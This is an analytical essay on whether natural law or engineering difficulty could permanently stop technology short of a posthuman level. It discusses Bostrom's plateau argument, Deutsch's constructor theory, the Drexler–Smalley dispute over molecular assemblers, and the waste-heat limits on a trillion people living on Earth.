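# Could Physical Law or Engineering Difficulty Permanently Halt Technology Below a Transformative Level?

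## What a permanent plateau is and what could explain one

A permanent plateau is a possible future in which civilisation survives and keeps improving its technology for some decades or centuries, then stops advancing for good at a level where people still live recognisably human lives. Discussions of humanity's long-term future tend to overlook this possibility and assume that technology will either keep advancing or end in disaster. The usual starting point is *The Future of Humanity* (2009), first circulated in 2007, in which Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University, calls this outcome a plateau and considers what could cause it. He defines technology as all useful information that people can pass on to one another, which includes language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors, so a plateau would be a halt in methods and institutions as well as in hardware.

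Bostrom sorts possible futures into four families. In extinction scenarios, the human species dies out and leaves no successor. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers without ever escaping the cycle. In plateau scenarios, technological capability settles at some level and stays there. In posthumanity scenarios, technology, or the wealth it produces, radically alters the human condition. Bostrom finds recurrent collapse the most contrived of the four, because it requires a cause strong enough to bring down every new civilisation, too weak to kill off the species, and impossible for any civilisation to learn to avoid. He grants the plateau "a bit more staying power", because it is compatible with complete stasis, which a very stable political system might impose if it had much stronger means of surveillance and control.

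### Stasis now, or a halt later

He draws two curves that end in a plateau. One stays at or near the 2007 level. The other rises well above that level, then flattens short of any fundamental change in how people live.

Bostrom's case against the flat curve rests mostly on trends. Stasis would mean that humanity has only now reached its final condition, even though the historian of technology Vaclav Smil, whom he quotes, judges that the last six generations have lived through the fastest and deepest change in recorded history. It would also break the trend of economic growth. Extrapolating from the half-century before he wrote, Bostrom calculates that the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100. These factors look high, since they imply growth of more than 4 per cent a year. Elsewhere in the paper he gives a doubling time of about twenty years, which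 would make the world roughly four times richer by 2050 and twenty-five times richer by 2100, still far from stasis.

He also lists advances that people can already foresee, including virtual reality, drugs that reshape mood and character, machine intelligence, and control over the biochemistry of ageing. (Someone who kept a 20-year-old's yearly risk of death for life would have a life expectancy of about a thousand years.) He asks readers who doubt that these advances will ever arrive whether they think them infeasible or just further off, and whether they would rule them out even over 10,000 years rather than 50.

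Trends are much weaker evidence against the second curve, in which technology advances and then levels off for ever. A world that will grow for another three centuries and then level off looks the same today as one that will never level off. It also isn't obvious that innovation is still speeding up, since Bostrom himself reports that Smil regards the 1880s as the most innovative decade in history. Something must make such a curve level off, so Bostrom stops relying on trends and looks for the cause.

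### The posthuman threshold

Whether a halt counts as a plateau below the posthuman level depends on where that level lies. Bostrom uses "posthuman condition" for a state of the world with at least one of six characteristics:

- a population above one trillion people;
- a life expectancy above 500 years;
- cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum, in a large fraction of the population;
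- near-complete control over sensory input, for most people and most of the time;
- psychological suffering that has become rare;
- any other change as large or as profound as one of these.

Meeting any one of these criteria is enough. The paper puts world population at 6.6 billion and average life expectancy at 67 years, so the first two criteria require increases of about 150-fold and sevenfold. Sufficiently good psychiatry might meet the fifth in a world otherwise much like the present one. Predicting a plateau therefore means predicting that humanity will stay below every one of these thresholds, including the unspecified one in the last item. None of the criteria requires people to alter their own biology, and Bostrom says he is concerned with a level of technological or economic development, however it is reached.

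He concedes the definition's "vagueness and arbitrariness" and excuses it by saying that the rest of the paper is just as schematic. The arbitrariness does little harm, since changing 500 years to 400 would hardly affect the argument. The vagueness of the sixth item matters more, because it lets a defender of the argument classify almost any drastic change as posthuman.

Obtaining a capability does not imply using it, as Bostrom remarks. The first five criteria on his list describe how people live, but the plateau to be explained here is a halt in what they are able to do. A civilisation that knew how to extend life to 600 years but chose not to would remain in the human condition by that list, yet its technology would have reached a transformative level, meaning one sufficient to bring about a posthuman condition.

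### Technological maturity and the charge of catastrophe

Technological maturity is a separate and usually much higher threshold. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defines it as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest level humanity could feasibly reach. He expects a mature civilisation to be able to settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and run emulations of whole brains on very powerful computers. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) describes human nature at that stage as "entirely malleable". A society identical to today's except that people live to 510 would be posthuman by the list above but far from technologically mature.

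In his 2013 paper, Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as a class of existential catastrophe. Its three forms are plateauing, recurrent collapse, and a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. He describes plateauing as progress that flattens out perhaps somewhat above the present level but "far below technological maturity".

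Bostrom counts a permanent plateau as an existential catastrophe, even if the world stayed stable and comfortable, because of how much future value would be lost. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that either ends Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or permanently and drastically destroys its potential for desirable development, and a plateau would do the second. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, that makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life. His lower bound for biological humans spread across the accessible universe is 10<sup>34</sup> years. A civilisation that never acquired the means to leave Earth would realise about one part in 10<sup>16</sup> of that, and far less if one counts minds running on computers, for which his lower bound is 10<sup>54</sup> subjective years. The comparison assumes that the value of lives adds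 up and does not depend on when they occur. Bostrom argues that several other moral outlooks also give reasons to avoid such a loss, but he grants that it is not a conceptual truth that existential catastrophes are bad.

Bostrom defines maturity relative to what is feasible. If natural law capped technology below the posthuman level, a civilisation that reached the cap would therefore be mature, and no one would have lost anything they could have had. Much the same holds for an engineering obstacle that no amount of effort could overcome, at least on a strict reading of "feasibly". A halt is most clearly a catastrophe when humanity could have avoided it, as in Bostrom's example of plateauing, where a stable global regime blocks further change.

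### What counts as permanent

If research stopped everywhere for a thousand years and then resumed, the halt would be a delay rather than a plateau in Bostrom's sense, because humanity would still get whatever the later research produced. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) classes even a worldwide dark age as an endurable risk, provided that it passes. Bostrom (2013) calls a delay of several million years "brief" when the question is how well humanity eventually uses the resources of the cosmos.

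A plateau is permanent if it lasts as long as the civilisation does, even if that is not forever. This definition follows a footnote in the 2013 paper, which says that cycles of recurrent collapse need only go on for a very long time and end in extinction before maturity. A civilisation confined to Earth could last at most about a billion years, after which the brightening sun may make the planet uninhabitable. Baum, in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, also finds it unlikely that anything like the status quo will persist into the distant future, particularly because of long-term astronomical processes.

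Over such spans, even a small chance of escape adds up. A plateau with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in any given century has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million. If the chance of ending stays constant, the plateau is certain to end eventually. It has a real prospect of lasting for ever only if that chance shrinks from century to century, fast enough that the chances for all future centuries add up to a finite sum. Bostrom makes this point about recurrent collapse and applies the general idea to plateaus, arguing that the longer the period, the less likely technology is to stay within a narrow band.

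A plateau can also end in extinction, and he perhaps gives this too little weight. Let *b* be the chance per century of a breakthrough to the posthuman level and *e* the chance of extinction, both small and constant. The probability that extinction comes first is then *e*/(*b* + *e*), which is one half if the two chances are equal. A halt could therefore be permanent in the relevant sense without being especially stable, as long as civilisation was also fragile, although the plateau family would then be harder to distinguish from the extinction family.

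Permanence also limits the possible causes. A law of nature can make a plateau permanent, because the chance of a breakthrough it forbids is zero in every century. Shortages of money, public indifference and bad runs of research can all end, so they do not by themselves make a plateau permanent.

### The argument by elimination

Bostrom considers three candidates for the cause of a permanent halt, namely natural law, technological difficulty and a collective decision to stop. He finds each of them implausible. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

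- **P1.** If technological capability levels off permanently below the posthuman level while civilisation survives, the cause is natural law, technological difficulty or a collective decision to stop.
- **P2.** The laws of nature permit a posthuman condition, and they put no fundamental obstacle in the way of developing the technologies for it.
- **P3.** Difficulty that divides into individually feasible steps delays a development without preventing it.
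- **P4.** Difficulty that does not divide in this way (a complexity barrier) would have to block every route to a posthuman condition, and it is unlikely to do so.
- **P5.** A decision to stop would have to be global and permanent without itself creating a posthuman condition, and this too is unlikely.
- **C.** A permanent plateau below the posthuman level is therefore unlikely.

Bostrom judges stasis and plateau to be "relatively unlikely" scenarios, but the doubts that remain about each possible cause add up. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone gives natural law a 2 per cent chance of causing a permanent halt, engineering difficulty 5 per cent and a decision to stop 10 per cent. They should then put the chance of a plateau at up to 17 per cent, plus something for causes nobody has thought of.

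That last allowance concerns P1, which Bostrom does not defend. In a 2002 paper, he used the word "crunch" for any future in which human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. His list of possible causes was longer there: resource depletion, a misguided world government or some other static social equilibrium, "dysgenic" pressures, sheer technological difficulty, and something unforeseen. Most of these fit the later scheme. The static equilibrium corresponds to the decision to stop. Resource depletion falls under collapse because, in his account, it mainly prevents recovery after some other disaster. The dysgenic worry was that less intellectually gifted people might have more children for so many generations that the species lost the talent an advanced society needs. Bostrom set it aside because natural selection in humans is far too slow to matter before other developments,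 such as genetic engineering, overtake it. The unforeseen cause has no place in the later scheme. In 2002 he judged a crunch much less probable than sudden extinction, but added that a substantial slowdown in technological and economic development would be a reason to reconsider that judgment.

P2 has the least support in the text. Bostrom gives it four sentences and a footnote citing Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler, Ray Kurzweil and himself, all of whom are sympathetic to the idea of radical technological change. The premise may well be true, but supporting it requires numbers that the paper does not supply.

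If neither natural law nor difficulty explains a permanent plateau, the remaining explanation is a decision to stop. "Decision" is a loose word here, since Bostrom includes institutions and attitudes that block development without anyone intending them to. This explanation is compatible with his Technological Completion Conjecture, which says that humanity will obtain all important basic capabilities that possible technology could provide, if development efforts do not effectively cease. He raises four challenges to it. First, enough unwillingness must arise to overcome what looks like an inexorable process of innovation. Second, the halt must reach every country and every underground movement. Third, it must last for tens of thousands of years and beyond. Fourth, whatever secures the halt must not itself bring about a posthuman condition, as mind control or a global surveillance system used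 to steer human development might. A motive is easy enough to imagine. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers the possibility of a level of technology at which civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation by default, and people who believed they were approaching it would have good reason to stop. Permanence is harder to explain, though Bostrom suggested in 2013 that ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation might make a regime impossible to overthrow. The fourth challenge is aimed at such tools, and its strength depends on how one reads the criteria for a posthuman condition. Even complete surveillance does not by itself meet any of the five specific criteria. Only the sixth could make a closely watched but otherwise ordinary world posthuman, and a reader who finds that unconvincing will think P5 weaker than Bostrom does.

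## What it means for a technology to be physically possible

Premise P2 concerns both what the laws of nature permit and what people can develop. A technology is physically possible if no law of nature forbids it, whatever it would cost and whether or not anyone knows how to make it. It is attainable if a civilisation starting from where we are now could reach it with finite resources and time. Attainable technologies are a subset of physically possible ones, perhaps a much smaller one. Someone could therefore accept the first half of P2 and reject the second, because a machine might be able to exist and run even though nobody could ever build it.

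### Four kinds of obstacle

When people cannot do something, the reason may be any of these:

- a prohibition, meaning that a law of nature forbids it;
- a shortage, meaning that the laws allow it but the matter, energy or time it needs is not available;
- a missing path, meaning that the thing could exist and work, but no sequence of actions leads to it from here;
- ignorance, meaning that nobody yet knows how.

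Physical law forbids a perpetual motion machine, meaning an engine that delivers energy forever without drawing on any source. In *Constructor Theory*, the physicist David Deutsch (2012) compares two ways of explaining to an inventor why such a machine would fail. One is that a certain axle exerts too little torque on a certain wheel, and the other is that the machine would violate a conservation law. Both explanations may be true, but an inventor who understands only the first could waste years modifying the machine.

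Faster-than-light travel also looks physically impossible, though the case against it is perhaps less secure. According to special relativity, the energy needed to accelerate an object grows without limit as its speed approaches that of light, so no finite amount could bring it to light speed. Its kinetic energy is about six times its rest energy (*mc*²) at 99 per cent of light speed and about seventy times at 99.99 per cent. General relativity leaves a possible loophole, since its equations have solutions in which space carries a ship along. The best-known of these require negative energy in amounts that nobody has shown to be physically possible. Like any claim that physics forbids something, the claim that it forbids faster-than-light travel depends on current knowledge.

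No known law rules out a particle accelerator the size of the galaxy, but whether a civilisation could build and use one depends on the resources it can reach and how long it can wait. A ring 100,000 light years across would have a circumference of about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> metres. At two tonnes of equipment per metre, it would weigh about as much as the Earth. The galaxy contains that much matter many times over, but a civilisation confined to one planet would have to use up the planet and would still have no way of putting the parts in place. A civilisation spread across the galaxy might be able to build the ring, but a particle would take more than 300,000 years to complete one lap.

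Some resource shortages would limit every civilisation, and they can rule out a task as firmly as a physical law would. For example, suppose a lock opens only to one random string of 1,000 binary digits. Each attempt is easy, but there are about 10<sup>301</sup> such strings, and trying them one after another would take far more operations than the observable universe could supply, so no civilisation could complete the search.

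The border between the two depends partly on how one describes the task. Deutsch's example is turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into at least a mass *M* of gold with energy of at most *E*. Relativity makes this impossible when *E* is less than (*M* − *m*)*c*², and any real process would need more. On a graph of *m* against *E*, the line that separates possible tasks from impossible ones also shows the minimum energy needed to make the gold. Making gold from hydrogen is possible, but making a kilogram of gold from a gram of hydrogen with one joule is not. Likewise, the search for the key is possible with no limit on time and equipment, but impossible if everything has to fit inside the observable universe.

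None of these cases lacks a path from present conditions to the technology. Deutsch imagines one that does, a transformation that needs conditions found only in the early universe, which nobody could recreate today whatever they knew. A more familiar example that comes close is the ribosome, the structure that makes proteins in living cells. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of nanotechnology research in the United States, describes the bacterial ribosome as a machine of about 55 different proteins, all of which come from other ribosomes. Making another ribosome is routine in a world that already has them. But someone who knew only how a finished ribosome works could not tell whether there was a way to make the first one, though evolution evidently found one on Earth.

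Ignorance is the least likely of the four to explain a permanent plateau. A shortage is permanent only if the technology requires more than the civilisation could ever obtain, and a missing path is permanent only if no later discovery can open one.

### Deutsch's dichotomy

Deutsch argues that, given the right knowledge, people could bring about any transformation that the laws of nature don't forbid. The claim belongs to constructor theory, his proposal to restate physics in terms of which transformations someone or something can cause, which ones nothing can cause, and why. Physicists usually predict what will happen from an initial state and laws of motion, which leaves little room for statements about what could happen.

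He defines a constructor as anything that can cause a transformation in other things without losing its ability to do so again. A catalyst is a constructor, and a car factory is approximately one. A task is a set of permitted starting states, each paired with the end states that count as success. Its specification must include every necessary input and unavoidable by-product. A machine with a hidden battery therefore does not perform the task of running without fuel. It was never a constructor for that task, as becomes clear when the battery runs out.

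Real constructors make errors and wear out, so the definition of possibility has to allow for imperfection. Deutsch calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could retain its ability to do so, and impossible otherwise. By this standard, one lucky success is not enough to make a task possible, though a possible task may still require enormous resources.

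He defends the dichotomy by arguing that a task no law forbids can face only two kinds of obstacle. Nobody may happen to perform it, which would be an accident, or people may lack the knowledge or wealth to do so, which he calls a parochial obstacle because it comes from their particular circumstances. If an obstacle had to remain whatever knowledge people applied to it, a true statement of that fact would express a law of nature, and the task would be forbidden.

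The argument needs a firm distinction between what never happens and what cannot happen, and some philosophers deny that there is one. Norman Swartz, whom Deutsch cites, argued in 1995 that laws of nature are regularities, meaning general truths about what does happen. If that is right, the fact that nobody ever performs a certain task might itself be a law, and Deutsch could not dismiss it as an accident. Deutsch accepts that constructor theory is incompatible with this view. He defends his position by pointing to engineering studies which conclude that a proposed structure would collapse if built. Such a conclusion is meaningful even when it is the reason nobody builds the structure.

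In 2006, Harvey Brown and Christopher Timpson raised a different objection, to principles in physics generally. They argued that principles are less fundamental than theories about particular objects and forces, because principles do not explain what produces the regularities they describe. Deutsch replies that no theory can explain everything it refers to, and that principles have helped physicists discover new laws. He also concedes that the principles he proposes may be false.

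It is also questionable whether every obstacle that knowledge cannot remove is a law. The amount of matter within reach of the Earth rules out some projects whatever anyone knows, but it looks like a fact about how the universe began and developed, and few people would call it a law. Deutsch is aware of the problem. He counts a task as impossible if the laws would let a constructor for it go on existing but would never let anyone make one from natural resources, so in some cases he treats the lack of a way to make the constructor as a prohibition. He calls a task "pharaonic" when it includes making the constructor and finding the materials, after the biblical pharaoh who ordered his slaves to find their own materials for bricks. He admits that whether a pharaonic task is possible depends partly on local conditions, but he hopes that the principles of constructor theory will turn out to determine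 the initial state of the universe, and with it which of these tasks are possible. Until someone establishes that conjecture, his two categories do not clearly cover obstacles that come from the initial state.

The phrase "given the right knowledge" can also leave out the resources needed to acquire that knowledge. Anyone who knows the 1,000 digits can open the lock in moments, so opening it is possible by Deutsch's standard. But if nobody kept a record of the digits, the only way to find them is a search that needs more operations than the universe can supply. Most research is easier than this, because a partly correct theory usually works better than a wrong one and helps researchers decide where to look next. The lock gives no such clues, because a string with 999 correct digits fails in the same way as one with none.

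### How "possible" falls short of "attainable"

Deutsch's treatment of wealth makes the two notions differ most. He defines wealth as the set of transformations a person or civilisation could perform without generating new knowledge, and he counts a lack of wealth as parochial. This is reasonable because what looks like poverty is often ignorance. Uranium ore, for example, was worth little until physicists learned how to get energy out of it. Deutsch expects wealth to consist almost entirely of knowledge once there are universal constructors, machines that could be programmed to perform any task that any programmable constructor could perform.

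Energy is conserved, however, so knowledge cannot create it, and a civilisation can never use more energy than it can reach. By Deutsch's definition, people who never leave the Earth face only a parochial obstacle to building an accelerator the size of the galaxy, but they will still never build one. A parochial obstacle can therefore be permanent, and an obstacle only has to be permanent to cause a plateau.

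His definition of what a computer can do is similarly idealised, because it counts every computation the machine could perform with an unlimited supply of extra memory. Without that allowance no computer would be universal, since there is no upper limit on the memory a computation can require. The convention suits the theory of computation, but it includes computations too large for the universe to hold.

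Deutsch's conjectured composition principle resembles Bostrom's premise about feasible steps (P3). According to the principle, a network of possible tasks is itself a possible task if the output of each is a suitable input for the next. Even if this is true, it does not follow that anyone has the resources to carry out the whole network. Someone who can afford any one brick may still be unable to afford a cathedral. P3 requires the steps to be feasible, which is a stronger condition than being possible, so a defender of the premise has to show that the resources will suffice for every step through to the last.

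Bostrom uses "possible" a little more strictly than Deutsch. In his Technological Completion Conjecture, a possible technology must be consistent with both physical laws and material constraints, so a machine that needed more matter than exists would not count. He says the conjecture would be false if, for example, an important capability depended on a possible technology so difficult that it stayed out of reach however long people worked on it. He therefore does not treat possible technologies as attainable by definition, and the claim that they can be attained needs an argument.

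### How to argue for possibility before anything exists

It is easier to show that something is impossible than that it is possible. Deutsch observes that physics as usually formulated can show that a task is impossible, but cannot show that one is possible until someone has designed a constructor for it. People who argue that an unbuilt technology is possible mainly use two methods.

An example in nature can show that a technology is physically possible. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight breaks no physical law long before anyone built an aeroplane, and cells show that molecular machines can build other molecular machines despite constant thermal jostling. Such examples are strong evidence because they prove that the thing can exist and that at least one path, evolution, has led to it. But they cover only things sufficiently similar, so birds don't prove that anything can fly faster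 than sound.

The alternative is to work out a design on paper, which Eric Drexler, an American theorist of nanotechnology, calls theoretical applied science. Bostrom describes it as studying possible physical systems, including ones nobody can yet build, through computer simulation and derivation from established laws. A practitioner specifies a structure and calculates whether it would hold together, how fast it would run, how often it would fail and how much energy it would use. Bostrom concedes that this method will not always give a definite yes or no, but he thinks it is arguably the best one available.

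A calculation can go wrong through bad physics, but also because it describes the wrong machine.

### Bickerton and the Moon

In 1926, A. W. Bickerton, a former professor of chemistry, claimed that no explosive could send anything to the Moon. To escape the Earth's gravity, a projectile must reach about 11.2 kilometres per second, and at that speed each gram of it has about 15,000 calories of kinetic energy. A powerful explosive such as nitroglycerine releases only about 1,500 calories per gram, so Bickerton argued that it could not lift even itself, let alone a load. A newspaper column called *Random Notes* made a similar argument in 1935. It gave the energy required as just over 15,000 calories per unit weight and reported that, according to experts, no known propellant was suitable.

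The figures and the law of energy conservation behind them are right, but the argument wrongly assumes that the explosive has to travel the whole way. A gun leaves its charge behind, and a rocket expels its burnt fuel as it goes, so the energy from many grams of fuel can go into one gram of payload. In terms of energy, a tenfold shortfall means only that each gram of payload needs at least ten grams of explosive.

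Conservation of momentum gives the actual requirement for a rocket. When a rocket of mass *m* expels a small mass d*m* backwards at a speed *u* relative to itself, its own speed rises by *u* d*m*/*m*. Adding up these small gains over the whole burn gives the rocket equation:

Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>)

Here Δ*v* is the total gain in speed, *m*<sub>0</sub> is the mass at launch, and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the mass left when the fuel is gone. If all the energy of nitroglycerine went into the motion of the exhaust, *u* would be about 3.5 kilometres per second. To gain 11.2 kilometres per second, the rocket would then have to weigh about 24 times as much at launch as at the end. If half the energy were wasted, the ratio would be about 87. Air resistance and gravity during the ascent raise the required ratio further, and the final mass has to include the empty tanks as well as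 the payload. The rocket would therefore have to be very large, but no law of nature forbids it.

Much depends on the rocket's efficiency, which the American physicist Robert Goddard (1919) had measured seven years before Bickerton made his claim. He defined efficiency as the kinetic energy of the expelled gases divided by the heat energy of the powder. For an ordinary rocket it was only 2 per cent, with an average exhaust speed of about 1,000 feet (300 metres) per second. At that speed, the ratio needed to escape the Earth is about 10<sup>16</sup>, so anyone judging by the rockets then in use had good reason to dismiss the idea. Goddard also set out to find how far a new design could raise the efficiency.

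Engineers can reduce the burden further by discarding parts of the rocket on the way up. *Dawn of the Space Age* (Harper, 1946) describes a carrier rocket that releases a two-ton rocket and then drops back to Earth, preferably with a parachute to protect the people below.

Other critics made the more basic mistake of thinking that a rocket needs air to push against, when it pushes against its own exhaust. According to a defence of Goddard's work in Scientific American, they were surprised that the Smithsonian Institution would support what they saw as the absurd idea of producing motion "by reaction against nothing". Goddard flew the world's first liquid-fuel rocket in 1926, the same year as Bickerton's claim, but did not announce the flight until a decade later, according to Air & Space's *The Misunderstood Professor*.

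An argument that something is impossible can be sound if it is limited to a specific method. *Prelude to the Space Age* reproduces a text in which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian theorist of spaceflight, considered how high a balloon could carry instruments. By his calculation, a balloon with a one-kilogram load could reach about 27 kilometres, where its volume would be 100,000 cubic metres. He concluded that no balloon could take instruments beyond the atmosphere, which was correct, but it did not rule out rockets. Bickerton's figures show just as reliably that a lump of nitroglycerine cannot carry all of itself to the Moon, but in Deutsch's terms, he had specified the wrong task.

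### Drexler and Smalley on molecular assemblers

Molecular assemblers are a harder case than spaceflight because nobody has built one. Drexler proposed them in *Engines of Creation* (1986) as devices that would guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. He expected that they could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, and would make possible the settlement of the solar system and something close to immortality. Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought assemblers were physically impossible. *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange of four letters between the two men in December 2003, with an introduction by Rudy Baum (*Nanotechnology*, 2003).

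Smalley's original objection, from 2001, was that a machine would have to hold each of the atoms involved in a reaction to control it. Its fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the available space and too sticky to let go. The Foresight Nanotech Institute, which Drexler helped to found, quotes Smalley's remark that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and bonds to neighbouring atoms would hold most atoms in place. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers.

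Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he objected that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and so cannot make anything that is unstable in water. He argued that living things cannot produce a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium, and that without such materials an assembler could not build a radio or a laser. He asked Drexler to describe any enzyme-like chemistry he had in mind that worked without water, since it would belong to a vast area of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries.

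Drexler replied that his proposed factories would contain no enzymes. Computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together, instead of leaving them to meet by chance in a solvent. Because molecules would meet only where the machine put them, most unwanted reactions would never start. He calculated that, with well-chosen reactants, such a device could carry out about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. He added that chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond by other methods, and that control over position would extend what they could do. He proposed that researchers use self-assembly to make simple molecular machines in solution, use these to gain limited control over position, and then use that control to build better machines.

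None of this persuaded Smalley. He wrote that when a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but mostly in the wrong way. The right reaction requires all the atoms to move in a particular way, and he argued that a machine that moves in only a few directions cannot control this. He thought the reactions that would work reliably would make "a very, very short list". Doing better, in his view, would require a tool much like an enzyme, which would need a liquid to work in. He took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work.

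Smalley's earlier argument about fingers rested on the size and stickiness of atoms, so if it had applied to Drexler's design, it would have come close to showing that the design was physically impossible. His later objection was mainly that nobody had described the necessary chemistry, which is a gap in knowledge, combined with a guess that there was little to discover. The Foresight Nanotech Institute emphasises that Smalley came to accept enzyme-like tools, but he accepted them only with the limits that water imposes. Drexler's case had changed too. Enzymes show that precise chemistry is possible in water, but nature provides no example of a dry factory, so he had to rely on calculation. Deutsch lists assemblers, along with fusion power and quantum computers, among the disputed technologies of recent decades, and says such disputes have had more to do with the participants' intuitions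 than with science.

The New Atlantis (2004) commented that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in the dozen years since he set out his ideas rigorously. That counts in his favour, but a design can survive criticism for a long time if nobody can test it.

Congress had meanwhile called for an assessment of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible. In self-assembly, components drift until they settle into stable arrangements, as water molecules do when they form ice. A committee of the National Research Council held a workshop in February 2005 and widened its task to include machines that could build complex systems with molecular precision. The committee judged self-assembly feasible for materials and fairly simple devices. Beyond some level of complexity, simple self-assembly fails because it cannot correct errors. If each join has a one-in-a-million chance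 of going wrong, a product with a million joins will be perfect about 37 per cent of the time, and one with ten million only about once in 22,000 attempts. Factories and living cells both avoid this problem by removing faulty parts before the next stage.

The committee also reviewed top-down approaches to atomic-scale fabrication. Researchers had used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple chemical reaction, and others had placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. The committee concluded that these results suggested no fundamental physical barrier prevents patterning at atomic dimensions, although a "vast gulf" separated such experiments from mass production. If the smallest features that factories could make, then 90 nanometres, kept halving every five years, they would reach the size of atoms in about forty years.

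The committee neither endorsed nor ruled out the kind of factory that Drexler proposed. It found that his arguments used accepted science, but that many of the key ideas had no experimental demonstration. It said that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that such systems might eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared his work to Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets and to current studies of space elevators. The comparison leaves open whether such factories will be built, since rockets reached space within about fifty years of Tsiolkovsky's paper but nobody has built a space elevator.

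The committee's most useful observation, which applies to theoretical applied science in general, is that finding a structure stable in a model shows that it can exist in principle, but not how to build it. The structures might be easy to make with the right tools, but those tools did not exist, and making them would be a similar problem. In terms of the four obstacles, the committee identified no prohibition and could not tell whether there was a path. It recommended funding experiments that could connect the models to something researchers could demonstrate.

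Later proposals partly avoid the problem of fingers. Randall (2007), of Zyvex Labs, describes a method in which a surrogate atom or molecule covers each binding site and keeps it unreactive. Removing the cover lets the right atom or molecule attach there. The machine controls where the reaction happens but does not have to hold the incoming atom or molecule, which may arrive by diffusion. The phosphorus experiment worked on the same principle, with a layer of hydrogen atoms as the cover. This approach answers Smalley's first objection for one method of construction, but it does little to answer his second, because each new material still needs a reaction that works reliably at the uncovered sites.

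Mainstream research has moved towards combining methods. The National Academies' *Triennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2016) cites a 2007 programme report that called for research on combining the directed assembly of molecules and particles with top-down manufacturing. No one has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler. Chemists still do not know how many reactions belong on Smalley's list of reliable ones, and they can add to it only by finding and testing each reaction.

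## Whether natural law sets a ceiling below the posthuman level

Bostrom hedges both halves of P2, writing that the laws of nature appear to permit a posthuman condition and that there appears to be no fundamental obstacle to developing the technologies for it. He refers readers to his six criteria for the first half, but these define a posthuman condition without showing that physics allows one. He relies mainly on the works in his footnote for the second.

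The logic of the argument supports his position, however. Meeting any one of the six criteria is enough to reach the posthuman level, so natural law could cause a plateau below it only by ruling out all six. The sixth is too vague to test, but the other five are specific enough to compare with known physical limits.

### A trillion people on Earth

A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, or roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day. In a rich economy, where people also heat buildings, travel and run factories, each person uses about 10 kilowatts. A trillion people would need 10<sup>14</sup> watts for food alone and 10<sup>16</sup> watts to live as people do in rich economies. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight (Gurses 2026, *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*). Food would take less than a thousandth of that,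 and energy use at the rich-economy level would take about a twelfth.

Farming would take a larger share, because plants capture light inefficiently. If crops turned 1 per cent of sunlight into food, feeding a trillion people would take 10<sup>16</sup> watts of light. Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, put the power available to a civilisation that lives on photosynthesis at only about 10<sup>13</sup> watts, a tenth of the power a trillion people would need from food. They give no derivation, but if the figure is roughly right, a trillion people on Earth would have to make most of their food by other means, such as industrial chemistry.

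Heat is a harder constraint than supply. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and if it comes from nuclear or fossil fuel, it adds to the heat the planet already gets from the Sun. The planet then warms until it radiates the extra power away. Because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, temperature rises only with the fourth root of the total power:

*T*/*T*<sub>0</sub> = (1 + *P*/*P*<sub>sun</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>

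Here *T*<sub>0</sub> is the temperature without the extra heat, *P* is the power people release, and *P*<sub>sun</sub> is the sunlight the planet absorbs. For a trillion people at 10 kilowatts each, *P*/*P*<sub>sun</sub> is 0.083 and the temperature rises by 2 per cent. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at about 255 kelvin, so the warming is about 5 kelvin. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) applies the same law to the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin, which makes the warming nearly 6 kelvin. The table uses this surface temperature to give the warming for a trillion people at several levels of energy consumption, assuming that all the heat is additional to the absorbed sunlight.

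| Power per person | Total power (watts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Surface warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 watts (food only) | 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.08% | 0.06 K |
| 2.3 kilowatts (present world average) | 2.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2% | 1.4 K |
| 10 kilowatts (rich economy) | 10<sup>16</sup> | 8% | 5.8 K |
| 88 kilowatts | 8.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 73% | 42 K |

Balbi and Lingam use two warming thresholds, 6 and 42 kelvin. They take the lower one from ecological models by Strona and Bradshaw, in which rapid warming of about 6 kelvin could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. After 42 kelvin of warming, the surface reaches about 330 kelvin, and the planet may begin to lose its water. A trillion rich people would therefore warm the Earth almost exactly to the lower threshold.

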